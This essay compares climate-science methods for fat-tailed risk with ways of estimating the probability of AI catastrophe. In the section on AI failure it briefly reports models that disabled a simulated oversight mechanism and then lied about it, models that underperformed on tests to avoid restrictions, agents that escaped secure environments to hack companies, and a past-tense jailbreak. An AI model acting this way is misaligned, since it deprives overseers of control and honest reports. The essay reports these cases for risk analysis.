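# Climate science methods for fat-tailed risk and their use in estimating AI catastrophe

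## What is uncertain in climate change and in AI risk

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth caused by people releasing carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, chiefly by burning coal, oil and gas. Scientists settled the basic mechanism long ago, but they are still uncertain how bad the worst outcomes could be and how probable they are. Over several decades, climate scientists and economists have developed methods for reasoning about such outcomes: fat-tailed probability distributions (whose tails shrink so slowly that extreme outcomes keep a noticeable probability), models that combine the climate and the economy, collections of models and scenarios, and formal procedures for questioning experts.

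Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control. None has happened, but governments still have to decide how much effort to put into preventing one, and analysts have begun to use some of the same tools as climate researchers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field produced with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, includes expert forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

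Whether a climate science method can be used to estimate AI risk depends a good deal on where the uncertainty is. Climate change and AI risk can both be broken down into a chain of causes, and theory and data constrain some links much better than others.

### From emissions to lost welfare

In the climate chain, emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, the higher concentration warms the planet, the warming does damage, and the damage makes people worse off.

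Future emissions depend on technology, political institutions and population, as Hopster (2021) explains in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, and they become more uncertain the further ahead one looks. Population forecasts have been fairly accurate, but political ambition is much harder to predict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, handles this uncertainty with scenarios, each of which describes a possible course of emissions without assigning it a probability. A climate model then produces a projection of how temperatures would change if emissions followed that course. Because the projection is conditional on the scenario, it should not be read as a prediction.

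Concentrations are less uncertain. Scientists measure the carbon dioxide in the air directly, and air bubbles in old ice extend the record back to long before industrialization, when the level was about 280 parts per million. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much of each year's emissions the oceans and land will continue to absorb.

The step from carbon dioxide concentration to warming depends most on physics. To a good approximation, long-run warming equals S × log₂(C/280), where C is the concentration in parts per million and S is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. At 560 parts per million, the logarithm is 1 and the warming equals S. Much of the uncertainty is therefore in S, which has been hard to narrow. Its accepted range stood at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for some four decades from 1979, until the IPCC narrowed its likely range to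 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021. S is hard to estimate because of feedbacks. Warming changes clouds, for instance, which in turn change the warming. Hopster adds that simulations typically leave out threshold effects such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and that every existing model misses some of the observed record by more than statistical error would allow. Natural swings such as El Niño, along with occasional large volcanic eruptions, add further uncertainty.

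Estimates of climate damage are subject to all of these uncertainties and to others of their own. Scientists are fairly confident about the kinds of harm to expect, but much less confident about how severe they will be and where they will occur. Global models are poor at predicting what will happen in a single region, and some of the worst events are compound ones, such as heavy rain on already soaked ground or heatwaves that strike several food-growing regions at once.

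The last link, from damage to lost welfare, is partly a matter of ethics. Economists use a discount rate to reduce the weight of future costs. At 1% a year, a loss of $100 a century from now counts as about $37 today; at 5% it counts as 76 cents. The choice of rate depends partly on whether future people will be richer, which is a factual question, and partly on how much their interests should count, which is a moral question that measurement can't settle.

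The climate chain therefore has a physical core with human behaviour and human values at either end.

### From capability to large-scale harm

In the corresponding chain for AI, systems become more capable, people deploy them, a system fails or someone misuses it, the safeguards fail too, and the harm grows to some scale.

Engineers have long analysed dangerous machinery by splitting an accident into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them, as the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did for nuclear accidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, doubt that this method can be applied to AI without heavy adaptation, because it relies on analysts being able to identify most of the ways to fail in advance. A reactor has a bounded list of components, whereas a general-purpose AI system, which can take on many kinds of task, works in open-ended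 surroundings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

Researchers have plenty of data on the growth of AI capabilities but little theory to explain it. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up, puts the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven months. No accepted theory explains why these trends should continue or when they should bend, so Bengio and colleagues treat a plateau, steady progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as all plausible. The measurements are also imperfect, since scores on tests before release do not reliably predict what a system does in use.

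The number of people who use AI is fairly easy to count, and the UN panel puts it at over a billion a week for conversational systems. The risk of catastrophe probably depends less on this number than on how AI is deployed. Bengio and colleagues identify three relevant features of a deployment, which are how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid rather than a customer help desk, for example), what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. Developers and regulators have only partial information about these features, because one model may underlie applications in many sectors and countries.

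The evidence on AI failure and misuse comes partly from real events and partly from experiments. Criminal and state-linked groups are known to use AI in cyberattacks. For systems that act against their developers' wishes, most of the evidence in the February 2026 safety report came from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged at the time that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes later incidents outside the laboratory, in which agents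 from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, but part of this link has now been observed rather than conjectured.

The reliability of AI safeguards is hard to quantify. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a quantified reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues find that nobody can yet give a comparable assurance for AI. Users have bypassed safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Developers respond by layering several safeguards, which helps to the extent that the layers fail independently. Three layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures were independent, but close to one time in ten if the same trick defeated all three. It is mostly unknown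 which figure is closer to the truth.

The scale of harm is the most uncertain part of AI risk. Some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so neither view can be compared with past cases.

Bengio and colleagues, who drew on work published before December 2025, call the evidence base uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical argument, and they found it insufficient to determine whether the behaviour of today's AI systems would scale up to a loss of control. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting on thin evidence may entrench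 useless or harmful rules, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. The UN panel reached much the same position in July 2026.

### What a probability means, and what it leaves out

"Probability" has at least two meanings. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens over many repetitions, such as the share of years in which a river floods. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, given their evidence. Both follow the same arithmetic, so someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.25 must give its absence 0.75. A record of past floods can show that a frequency is wrong, but whether a single event happens is very little evidence of whether 0.25 was a sensible degree of belief beforehand.

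The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every "p(doom)", the popular name for someone's probability of an AI apocalypse, is a degree of belief. A statement that climate sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding some figure is also a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because there is only one Earth and its climate sensitivity has a particular value. However, the climate estimate is based on a great deal of physics and measurement.

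A related distinction is between randomness and ignorance, which risk analysts call "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Which face will land upward is random, but the hidden faces are fixed and you just don't know what is on them. Looking at them would remove the ignorance but not the randomness. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if none of the hidden faces has one and 4/6 if all of them do. This uncertainty about the probability itself is called second-order uncertainty. Extrapolating from the visible faces gives 1/3, but that number alone doesn't show that half the faces were hidden. Lohn proposes reporting two other quantities, Belief and Plausibility, alongside it.

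Climate change involves a lot of both randomness and ignorance. El Niño will keep fluctuating however good the models become, while better observation of clouds can in principle narrow the estimated range for climate sensitivity. Hopster warns that scientists cannot always tell which kind of uncertainty they are dealing with. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk, though some parts can be treated as random. For example, Lohn cites evidence that models that have begun to deceive continue 85% of the time. When a model would start to deceive and how society would react are unknown.

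Deep uncertainty is a more severe kind, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Hopster takes the idea from research on decision-making, notably work by Lempert and colleagues in 2003, and considers it very common in climate policy. The dispute over discount rates concerns the value of outcomes, and the IPCC acknowledges uncertainty about probabilities by refusing to assign them to its emission scenarios. In AI risk, experts disagree about the right model as well.

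### A 250-fold disagreement

Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a "skeptic" group put it at 0.001. The ratio is 250. (The Forecasting Research Institute, which brought 22 such people together to argue the matter out, gives 20% and 0.12% in its summary, a ratio nearer 170. Lohn, for that matter, calls the event an existential catastrophe in one place and extinction by 2100 in another, and those need not be the same thing.)

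A gap this large is enough to change the answer to most policy questions. Suppose a measure would remove the risk entirely and would cost 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy. On simple expected cost, the concerned group should value the measure at twenty-five times its cost, and the skeptics should value it at a tenth of its cost.

The chain may help explain how sensible people could reach such different estimates without any single large disagreement about the facts. If a catastrophe needs all five links, its probability is the product of five numbers, each conditional on the links before it. Someone who gives every link a probability of 0.76 arrives at 0.25, while someone who gives every link 0.25 arrives at 0.001. A threefold difference at each link, which is unsurprising for such uncertain questions, becomes a 250-fold difference in the result. There is no evidence that the two groups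 actually reasoned this way, and a single chain can also mislead by leaving out other routes to the same disaster.

### Four differences that could break the analogy

It is unclear whether AI has an equivalent of the accepted physical theory behind climate projections. The greenhouse effect links greenhouse gas concentration to warming, so even a wide range for climate sensitivity is a range for a quantity in a known equation. AI researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the two usual ways to estimate a probability: deduction, because there is no theory to deduce it from, and induction, because human extinction by AI is too unlike any past event. One possible reply is that a steady empirical trend, such as the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, can substitute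 for theory, though it is fair to question how much any method can infer from such a trend.

Climate scientists test models by "hindcasting", which means checking whether a model reproduces the past. The observational record is short for this purpose, as Hopster notes, but indirect evidence extends it. For AI, a record of incidents is only starting to form. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents. Whether a count of small failures can help estimate the probability of an enormous one depends on the shape of the distribution that connects them.

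Estimates of AI risk may also go out of date faster than estimates in climate science. The 1979 range for climate sensitivity was still in use forty years later. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described agents that could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By the end of the year, the strongest agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. A survey or model that takes two years to produce may no longer describe the systems that exist when it appears.

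Forecasts can change what people do. In climate change this affects emissions, which is one good reason to make projections conditional on scenarios, but carbon dioxide traps the same heat whatever anyone predicts. In the AI chain, nearly every link consists of somebody's choices. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic put off the start of training for its next leading model until January 2027. The company also asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. Anthropic may have been acting on expected risk and so changing the risk. AI systems can react too. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. If an alarming estimate leads people to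 prevent the event, or a test changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure, it is unclear what the probability was an estimate of.

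## How fat tails arise, and whether AI harms have them

The tail of a distribution, which covers the extreme outcomes, matters most for a catastrophe. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) defines a fat tail as one whose probability approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. This makes its moment generating function, the average of e^(tX) for an outcome X and any positive number t, infinite. Because e^(tX) grows exponentially with X, the average can be finite only if large values of X become improbable fast enough to compensate. The average is finite for the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which has a thin tail, and infinite for the lognormal and the power law, which have fat tails. It is also finite for any distribution with a largest possible value, however slowly the probability declines towards that value.

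Under a power law, the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The table compares a standard normal distribution to a power law with α = 2, scaled so that both give the same chance of exceeding 2.

| Chance of exceeding | Normal | Power law (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 176 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 700 |

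Each doubling of x divides the power-law probability by four. The first doubling divides the normal probability by about 720, and the next divides it by about 50 billion. If α is 1 or less, the tail is so fat that the average outcome is infinite, unless something caps x.

### Feedback

A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warming alters water vapour, ice and clouds, and these changes cause more warming. If each degree of warming causes a further g degrees, the total warming is S = 1.2 × (1 + g + g² + …), which equals 1.2/(1 − g) as long as g is below 1. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed that this formula is enough to explain the long upper tail in estimates of climate sensitivity.

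If g is about 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, as was typical of the climate models of the time, the central value of S is 3.4 °C. Lowering g by one standard deviation reduces S to 2.5 °C, while raising it by the same amount increases S to 5.5 °C. An error that raises g therefore changes S more than an equal error that lowers it, and the difference grows as g approaches 1.

The shape of the tail follows from a change of variable. If h is the density of g, the density of S is h(1 − 1.2/S) × 1.2/S². As S grows, h(1 − 1.2/S) approaches the constant h(1), so the density falls as 1/S². The probability of exceeding S then falls as 1/S, which is a power law with α = 1.

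This result requires g to have some probability of being arbitrarily close to 1. If g had to stay below 0.9, S could not exceed 12 °C and the tail would be thin by Weitzman's definition. The bell curve in the example puts about 0.4% of its probability on values of g above 1, which would mean runaway warming that Roe and Baker call unphysical. They accept that the far tail comes from assuming a bell curve. However, they found that even without an extreme tail in g, reducing the uncertainty about g did little to change the probabilities just beyond the IPCC's range, which was then 2 to 4.5 °C. Their formula also fitted most published distributions quite well, although other researchers had produced these with a wide variety of methods.

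### Not knowing the spread

A fat tail can also arise without feedback, when someone knows that a quantity follows a normal distribution but not how wide the distribution is. Suppose the standard deviation is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. If it is 1, the chance of a value more than 5 above the mean is 1 in 3.5 million. If it is 3, the chance is 4.8%. The overall chance is the average of the two, 2.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the wider distribution.

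With only two candidate spreads, the tail is still thin, because beyond some point it follows the wider curve. But an analyst who has to estimate the spread from n observations, and knows nothing else about it, must average over every possible spread, however large. The result is a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls only as 1/x^(n−1).

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* with a correction estimated from six climate model experiments. They first used a normal distribution and then, as a test, a Student-t with five degrees of freedom. The middle 66% of the distribution hardly changed, and the 5–95% range became 22% wider. The probability of a value more than five units above the centre is about 1 in 490 under the t distribution, but 1 in 3.5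 million under the normal. An analyst can't learn much about which of the two is right from data in the middle of a distribution.

Weitzman considers this the more basic source of fat tails, and believes that mechanisms such as Roe and Baker's trace back to it. Most observations fall within the normal range of experience, so for events well outside that range, an analyst must rely on prior assumptions, which are largely subjective.

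### Weitzman's estimates of extreme warming

Weitzman took 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited in 2007 and gave them equal credibility. He averaged their estimates of the level that sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding, and got 7 °C. Judging by the upper tails, he put the chance of exceeding 10 °C at about 1%.

These studies left out the greenhouse gases that warming would itself release from permafrost and other soils. Weitzman used an estimate by Torn and Harte that such releases add about 0.067 to g. The 5% level, a sensitivity of 7 °C, corresponds to g = 0.828. Adding 0.067 gives 0.895, which raises the sensitivity to 1.2/(1 − 0.895), or about 11.5 °C. The 1% level, 10 °C, corresponds to g = 0.88, which becomes 0.947 and gives 22.6 °C. The same addition would raise a sensitivity of 3 °C by only 0.6 °C.

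Weitzman then rounded the two levels down to 10 °C and 20 °C and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His dismal theorem, the economic argument he built on such tails, does not depend on the exact figures. But later evidence suggests that the tail was not that heavy.

### How later evidence narrowed the range

Roe and Baker correctly predicted that the next IPCC report would give much the same range as the last. The 2013 report gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues estimated a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. Under their less favourable but still plausible assumptions, the upper end of the wider range rose to 5.7 °C. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a "very likely" range of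 2 to 5 °C. They have only medium confidence in the upper figure and say they cannot rule out values above 5 °C.

Most of the improvement came from combining different kinds of evidence about the same quantity. Sherwood and colleagues used studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since industrialization, and ancient climates, including the last ice age. If three independent pieces of evidence each make a sensitivity of 8 °C one-fifth as credible as 3 °C, averaging them, as Weitzman did with his 22 studies, leaves that ratio unchanged. Multiplying the three ratios, as the rules of probability require, makes 8 °C 1/125 as credible as 3 °C.

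The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence do not share errors, and Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors that might be shared. The main one they found was that the geographical pattern of warming could bias both the feedback studies and the historical record. Allowing for this raised the upper end of the range based on those two sources from 6.9 to 7.4 °C, a fairly small effect. A sensitivity above 4.5 °C would now require several unrelated surprises at once, such as clouds amplifying warming more than satellites and detailed models indicate, and dust and ice sheets having caused much less cooling in the last ice age than scientists have inferred.

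Better understanding of clouds also helped. Forster and colleagues report that uncertainty about the cloud feedback fell by about half from the previous assessment. By contrast, the range of sensitivities from climate models alone widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in one generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the next.

Roe and Baker's formula almost exactly reproduces the 5%, 50% and 95% points of Sherwood and colleagues' main estimate if g has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.08, down from about 0.13 in 2007. On this rough fit, the tail still has the same mathematical form, but the chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C is about 0.3%, rather than Weitzman's 5%.

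How much progress this represents on the worst cases depends on which earlier range it is compared with. Sherwood and colleagues say that, compared with the IPCC's 2013 range, the narrowing came almost entirely from raising the low end. The upper end also remains sensitive to assumptions. When they dropped the feedback studies and started from a prior in which all values of S were equally probable, the 95% point rose to 6.9 °C.

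More years of data may not settle the value of climate sensitivity. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulated what scientists could infer from future temperatures and ocean heat. They may be able to pin down a low sensitivity by the end of the century, but another 80 years of observations would not be enough to pin down a high one efficiently. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026) estimates sensitivity at below 3 °C using a statistical method that does not assume normally distributed shocks. However, the method treats all relationships as linear, so it leaves out feedbacks that change with temperature. Researchers have also tried to infer sensitivity from natural variations in temperature, but *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) notes that the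 physical interpretation of this method is contested, and still lists sensitivity as a central uncertainty.

AI risk has no obvious counterpart to climate sensitivity. Climate scientists narrowed the range of estimates for sensitivity because several independent records provide evidence about one fixed number, and because past extreme climates left traces, whereas AI researchers have no earlier AI transition to study.

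### Harm has a size, extinction does not

The number of people an AI event kills is a quantity, like warming, so its distribution can have a tail. Human extinction by a given date is a yes-or-no outcome, which can be coded as 1 or 0, leaving no values beyond 1 to form a tail. The same is true of any AI catastrophe defined by a fixed threshold. People can be extremely unsure about the probability of such an outcome, but the outcome itself is not "fat-tailed".

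Deaths have a limit too, at about eight billion, so their distribution has a thin tail by Weitzman's definition. A fat tail in AI deaths can therefore only mean that the distribution behaves like a power law over a long stretch below the limit. This claim is still important because an accident that kills 80 people and one that kills everybody are eight orders of magnitude apart.

For a one-off event, uncertainty about the probability itself (second-order uncertainty) reduces to a weighted average of the possible probabilities. The two figures in the dispute between concerned and skeptical forecasters are 0.25 and 0.001. Someone who gives each an equal chance of being right is in the same position as someone who tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 250 black balls in a thousand and the other with one, and then draws a ball. The chance that it is black is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.001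 = 0.1255, so the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is black is $0.1255.

The geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product, is 0.016. Someone who sold tickets at that price would lose an average of about 11 cents on each one. The chances of drawing and not drawing a black ball should also add up to 1, but the geometric mean of the two chances of *not* drawing one, 0.75 and 0.999, is 0.866, and 0.016 and 0.866 don't add up to 1. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities makes the chances add up to 1, but the result is 0.018, which is still far from the chance of drawing a black ball.

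The average depends almost entirely on the higher figure and its weight. Changing the skeptics' 0.001 to zero lowers the average only from 0.1255 to 0.125, whereas giving the concerned figure a 10% weight instead of 50% lowers it to 0.026. How seriously to take the high estimate therefore matters far more to the overall probability than whether the low estimate should be one in a thousand or one in a million.

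Second-order uncertainty still affects what people should learn from experience. If the first ball is white and goes back in the urn, the dangerous urn becomes less probable and the chance of black on the next draw falls from 0.1255 to 0.108. If the chance were known to be 0.1255, the white ball would not change it. Second-order uncertainty also affects repeated risks. The chance of drawing two black balls from the same urn is about 3.1%, twice what it would be if the chance on each draw were known to be 0.1255.

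### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates (2022) argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that people had overestimated the danger because they neglected uncertainty. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund. Its best estimate was that, if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work), the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is about 1.6%.

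Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps that would all have to happen. The averages were:

| Step, given the steps before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
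| Nobody deliberately tasks the AI with catastrophic actions | 62.5% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly everyone | 57.0% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. Bates then built thousands of artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six. Many of the products were very small, because one low answer makes the product low and the other answers, which can't exceed 100%, can't raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3% before the sixth is included. More than half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds across all the forecasts was 1.6%.

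The skewed distribution is real, but it does not make the event less probable. The simple average of the same artificial forecasts is about 9.65%, and this is the figure that corresponds to the chance of drawing a black ball. Critics of the essay made this objection soon after it appeared. In fact, if the steps are independent, uncertainty about them cannot lower the overall probability at all, since the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. (The 18.7% is higher than 9.65% because Bates had averaged the odds for each step, which gives more weight to answers near 100%.)

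The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why nobody has detected extraterrestrial civilizations. The number of civilizations can average one million even if there is a 99% chance that there are none, as long as there is a 1% chance that there are a hundred million. The average is misleading there because the question is whether the number is zero. In the AI version, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of catastrophe.

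Mixing different people's answers creates a further problem because the answers are not independent. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. In the earlier example, one person gives every link of a five-link chain 0.76 and the other gives 0.25, so their overall probabilities average about 0.127. If a computer picks between their answers afresh at every link, the average falls to 0.033, because most of the simulated forecasters combine optimistic and pessimistic answers. The effect also appears in the survey, where the simple average is about 17% when each respondent's six answers stay together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related criticism of models that represent safety as a series of layers, arguing that the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it might first seem to someone with no view about each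 layer.

Bates makes a stronger case that further research would be very valuable if it could reveal whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because the two call for different policies and a single average doesn't show this. Some also defend the geometric mean of odds as a way to combine experts' opinions, but that is a separate question from how to handle one's own uncertainty.

### Joining two forecasts with a power law

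The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's (LEAP) forecasts for two sizes of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

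We can treat these as two points on one curve to see what kind of tail they imply, though this is only an illustration and the Institute did not do it. Ten percent of humanity is about 820 million people, or 16 million times as many as 50. For a power law to fall from 62% to 5% over that range, α would have to be about 0.15, and for it to fall to 1%, about 0.25.

These curves are very flat. With α = 0.15, a tenfold increase in deaths reduces the probability by less than a third. At that value, about one in five AI events that killed at least 50 people would kill more than a million, and the chance of a million-death event by 2050 would be about 14%. Even with α = 0.25, one event in twelve would kill more than a million. If α were 1, the forecast of 62% for the smaller event would imply about a 1 in 26 million chance of the catastrophe.

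The two questions differ. The 62% estimate includes events that do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so the chance of 50 deaths alone must be lower. Using that lower figure would make the curve flatter still. The 62% estimate was also not conditional on slow or rapid progress, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

A simpler explanation is that the experts had different mechanisms in mind for the smaller and larger events. They most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Such events may have their own size distribution, in which the probability becomes negligible well below 820 million deaths. The 1% or 5% would then come from another mechanism, such as a system that escapes human control and prevents people from regaining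 it. Some panel members also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster reached the 10% threshold. In that case, a small event would reduce the chance of a large one, which a fixed power law cannot represent.

A few years of moderate accidents would be evidence about the probability of extinction if AI harms of all sizes follow one power law. But if catastrophes arise through separate mechanisms, infrastructure failures could fall sharply without changing the probability of catastrophe.

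### Feedback in AI research

Climate-style feedback could also give AI a fat tail. AI systems can help build better AI systems, a loop that Anthropic asked Congress to consider delaying. If each unit of improvement led to a further g units, the total improvement would be 1/(1 − g) times the initial one, just as with warming. A g of 0.5 would double it and a g of 0.9 would multiply it by ten, so a modest disagreement about g would become a large one about how much AI will improve.

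The resemblance weakens when g gets near 1. Roe and Baker could dismiss values above 1 as unphysical, but no comparable law rules them out for AI research. If g exceeded 1, each round of improvement would be larger than the last, and 1/(1 − g) would no longer mean anything. Growth would continue until some other limit stopped it, perhaps a shortage of computing power or the time experiments take. The important questions would then be how long each round lasts and where the limits are, and the climate sensitivity formula includes neither.

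In AI research, g is also unlikely to stay constant. Climate scientists can estimate the contributions of water vapour, ice and clouds separately and add them up, at least approximately, but g in AI research could rise as systems take over more of the work, or fall as the easy improvements run out. The loop amplifies capability rather than deaths. The number of deaths would depend on deployment, failures and safeguards as well, so a fat tail in capability would not establish a fat tail in harm.

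### What incident records could reveal

California's lawsuit over 80 loss-of-control incidents suggests that a usable record of AI failures may soon exist. An analyst could then measure each incident's size, such as money lost or people affected, and estimate α from how quickly incidents become rarer as size increases. With 80 incidents, the standard error would be about 11% of α. But the analyst would have to extend the curve over seven orders of magnitude. If the estimate of α were 1, an error of two standard errors would change the probability at the far end by a factor of about 40 in either direction, even if incident sizes did follow a power law.

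We would also learn little from the absence of a catastrophe. Even if the risk were 26% a year, there would be a 5% chance of going ten years without one, and by then the systems in use would hardly resemble those at the start. Past data can never include a human extinction, because no one would be left to study them.

Near misses could be more useful, because they show what happens in the steps before a disaster. Suppose developers recorded 1,000 harmful attempts, and 100 got past the first safeguard. If about 10 of those also got past the second, the two safeguards would appear to fail independently. If 80 did, the same weakness probably lets attempts past both, and a third safeguard of the same kind would help little. Analysts could measure this before a disaster happened and use the result to replace one of the guesses in a chain of conditional probabilities.

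That would require companies to report the attempts their safeguards stopped as well as those that succeeded, and to use the same definition of an incident from year to year. Otherwise a rise in the count could mean more danger, more users or better reporting. Even a complete record would miss a system that behaved well until it was capable enough to succeed in causing harm, because it would produce no near misses.

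## The dismal theorem and the objections to it

How much a government should spend on prevention depends on both how fat the tail is and how bad the outcomes in it are. Weitzman's dismal theorem combines the two in cost-benefit analysis, in which economists weight each possible gain and loss from a policy by its probability and compare the total with the policy's cost. Under a few ordinary-looking assumptions, the total has no upper limit, because the losses in the tail grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

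### The premises

Weitzman assumes two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. He sets present consumption, meaning all the goods and services people use, at 1. Future consumption, C, is uncertain and is what remains after climate damage and any efforts to adapt.

The second premise is that people's utility from consumption C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η, their relative risk aversion, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as they grow richer. Marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is then C^(−η). If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them, and cutting it to a hundredth makes the unit 10,000 times as valuable. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion because η is the same at every level of consumption.

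Third, the logarithm of future consumption, Y = ln C, equals μ + sZ, where μ is a known average, Z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is a scale parameter that multiplies the shock, much as climate sensitivity multiplies the effect of carbon dioxide. A Y of 0 means that future consumption equals present consumption, and a Y of −4.6 means that it is 99% lower.

Finally, nobody knows s. The analyst starts with a prior distribution proportional to s^(−k), in which a larger k puts less weight on large values of s, and then updates it on n observations of Y. Weitzman uses "observation" loosely, and each one could stand for the result of a scientific or economic study. The number n measures the amount of evidence, and k measures the strength of prior knowledge.

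We want to work out how much present consumption is worth giving up for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. For small amounts, this is β times the average of C^(−η), or equivalently of e^(−ηY), where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 for future utility.

### Why the sum has no limit

If s were known and Z were normal, the answer would be β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). This is finite but rises steeply with s. When η is 2, the factor that depends on s is about 7 for s = 1, about 3,000 for s = 2 and about 66 million for s = 3. Halving β, whose value climate economists have long disputed, only halves the answer.

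When s is unknown, the analyst must average over its possible values, and the result depends on how quickly large values become improbable. The density of an observation y, given s, is (1/s) × φ((y − μ)/s), where φ is the density of Z. For large s, this density is roughly a constant divided by s, so the n observations together contribute a factor of s^(−n). The prior contributes s^(−k), so the weight on large values of s falls as s^(−(n+k)).

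The density of a future y far out in the tail is the average of (1/s) × φ(y/s) over these weights. Substituting s = |y|/u moves a factor of |y|^(−(n+k)) outside the integral and leaves a constant inside. The density of very bad outcomes therefore falls as |y|^(−(n+k)), while marginal utility grows as e^(η|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so average marginal utility is infinite.

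More data makes n larger but never infinite, so it does not change this result. Z does not have to be normal, and the result holds even if Z is bounded, because s can be arbitrarily large. The result also holds for any other utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) notes that both parts of the argument already existed. Michael Schwarz had proved the result about tails in 1999, and John Geweke had pointed out the infinity for some fat-tailed distributions in 2001. Weitzman combined them and applied them to climate change.

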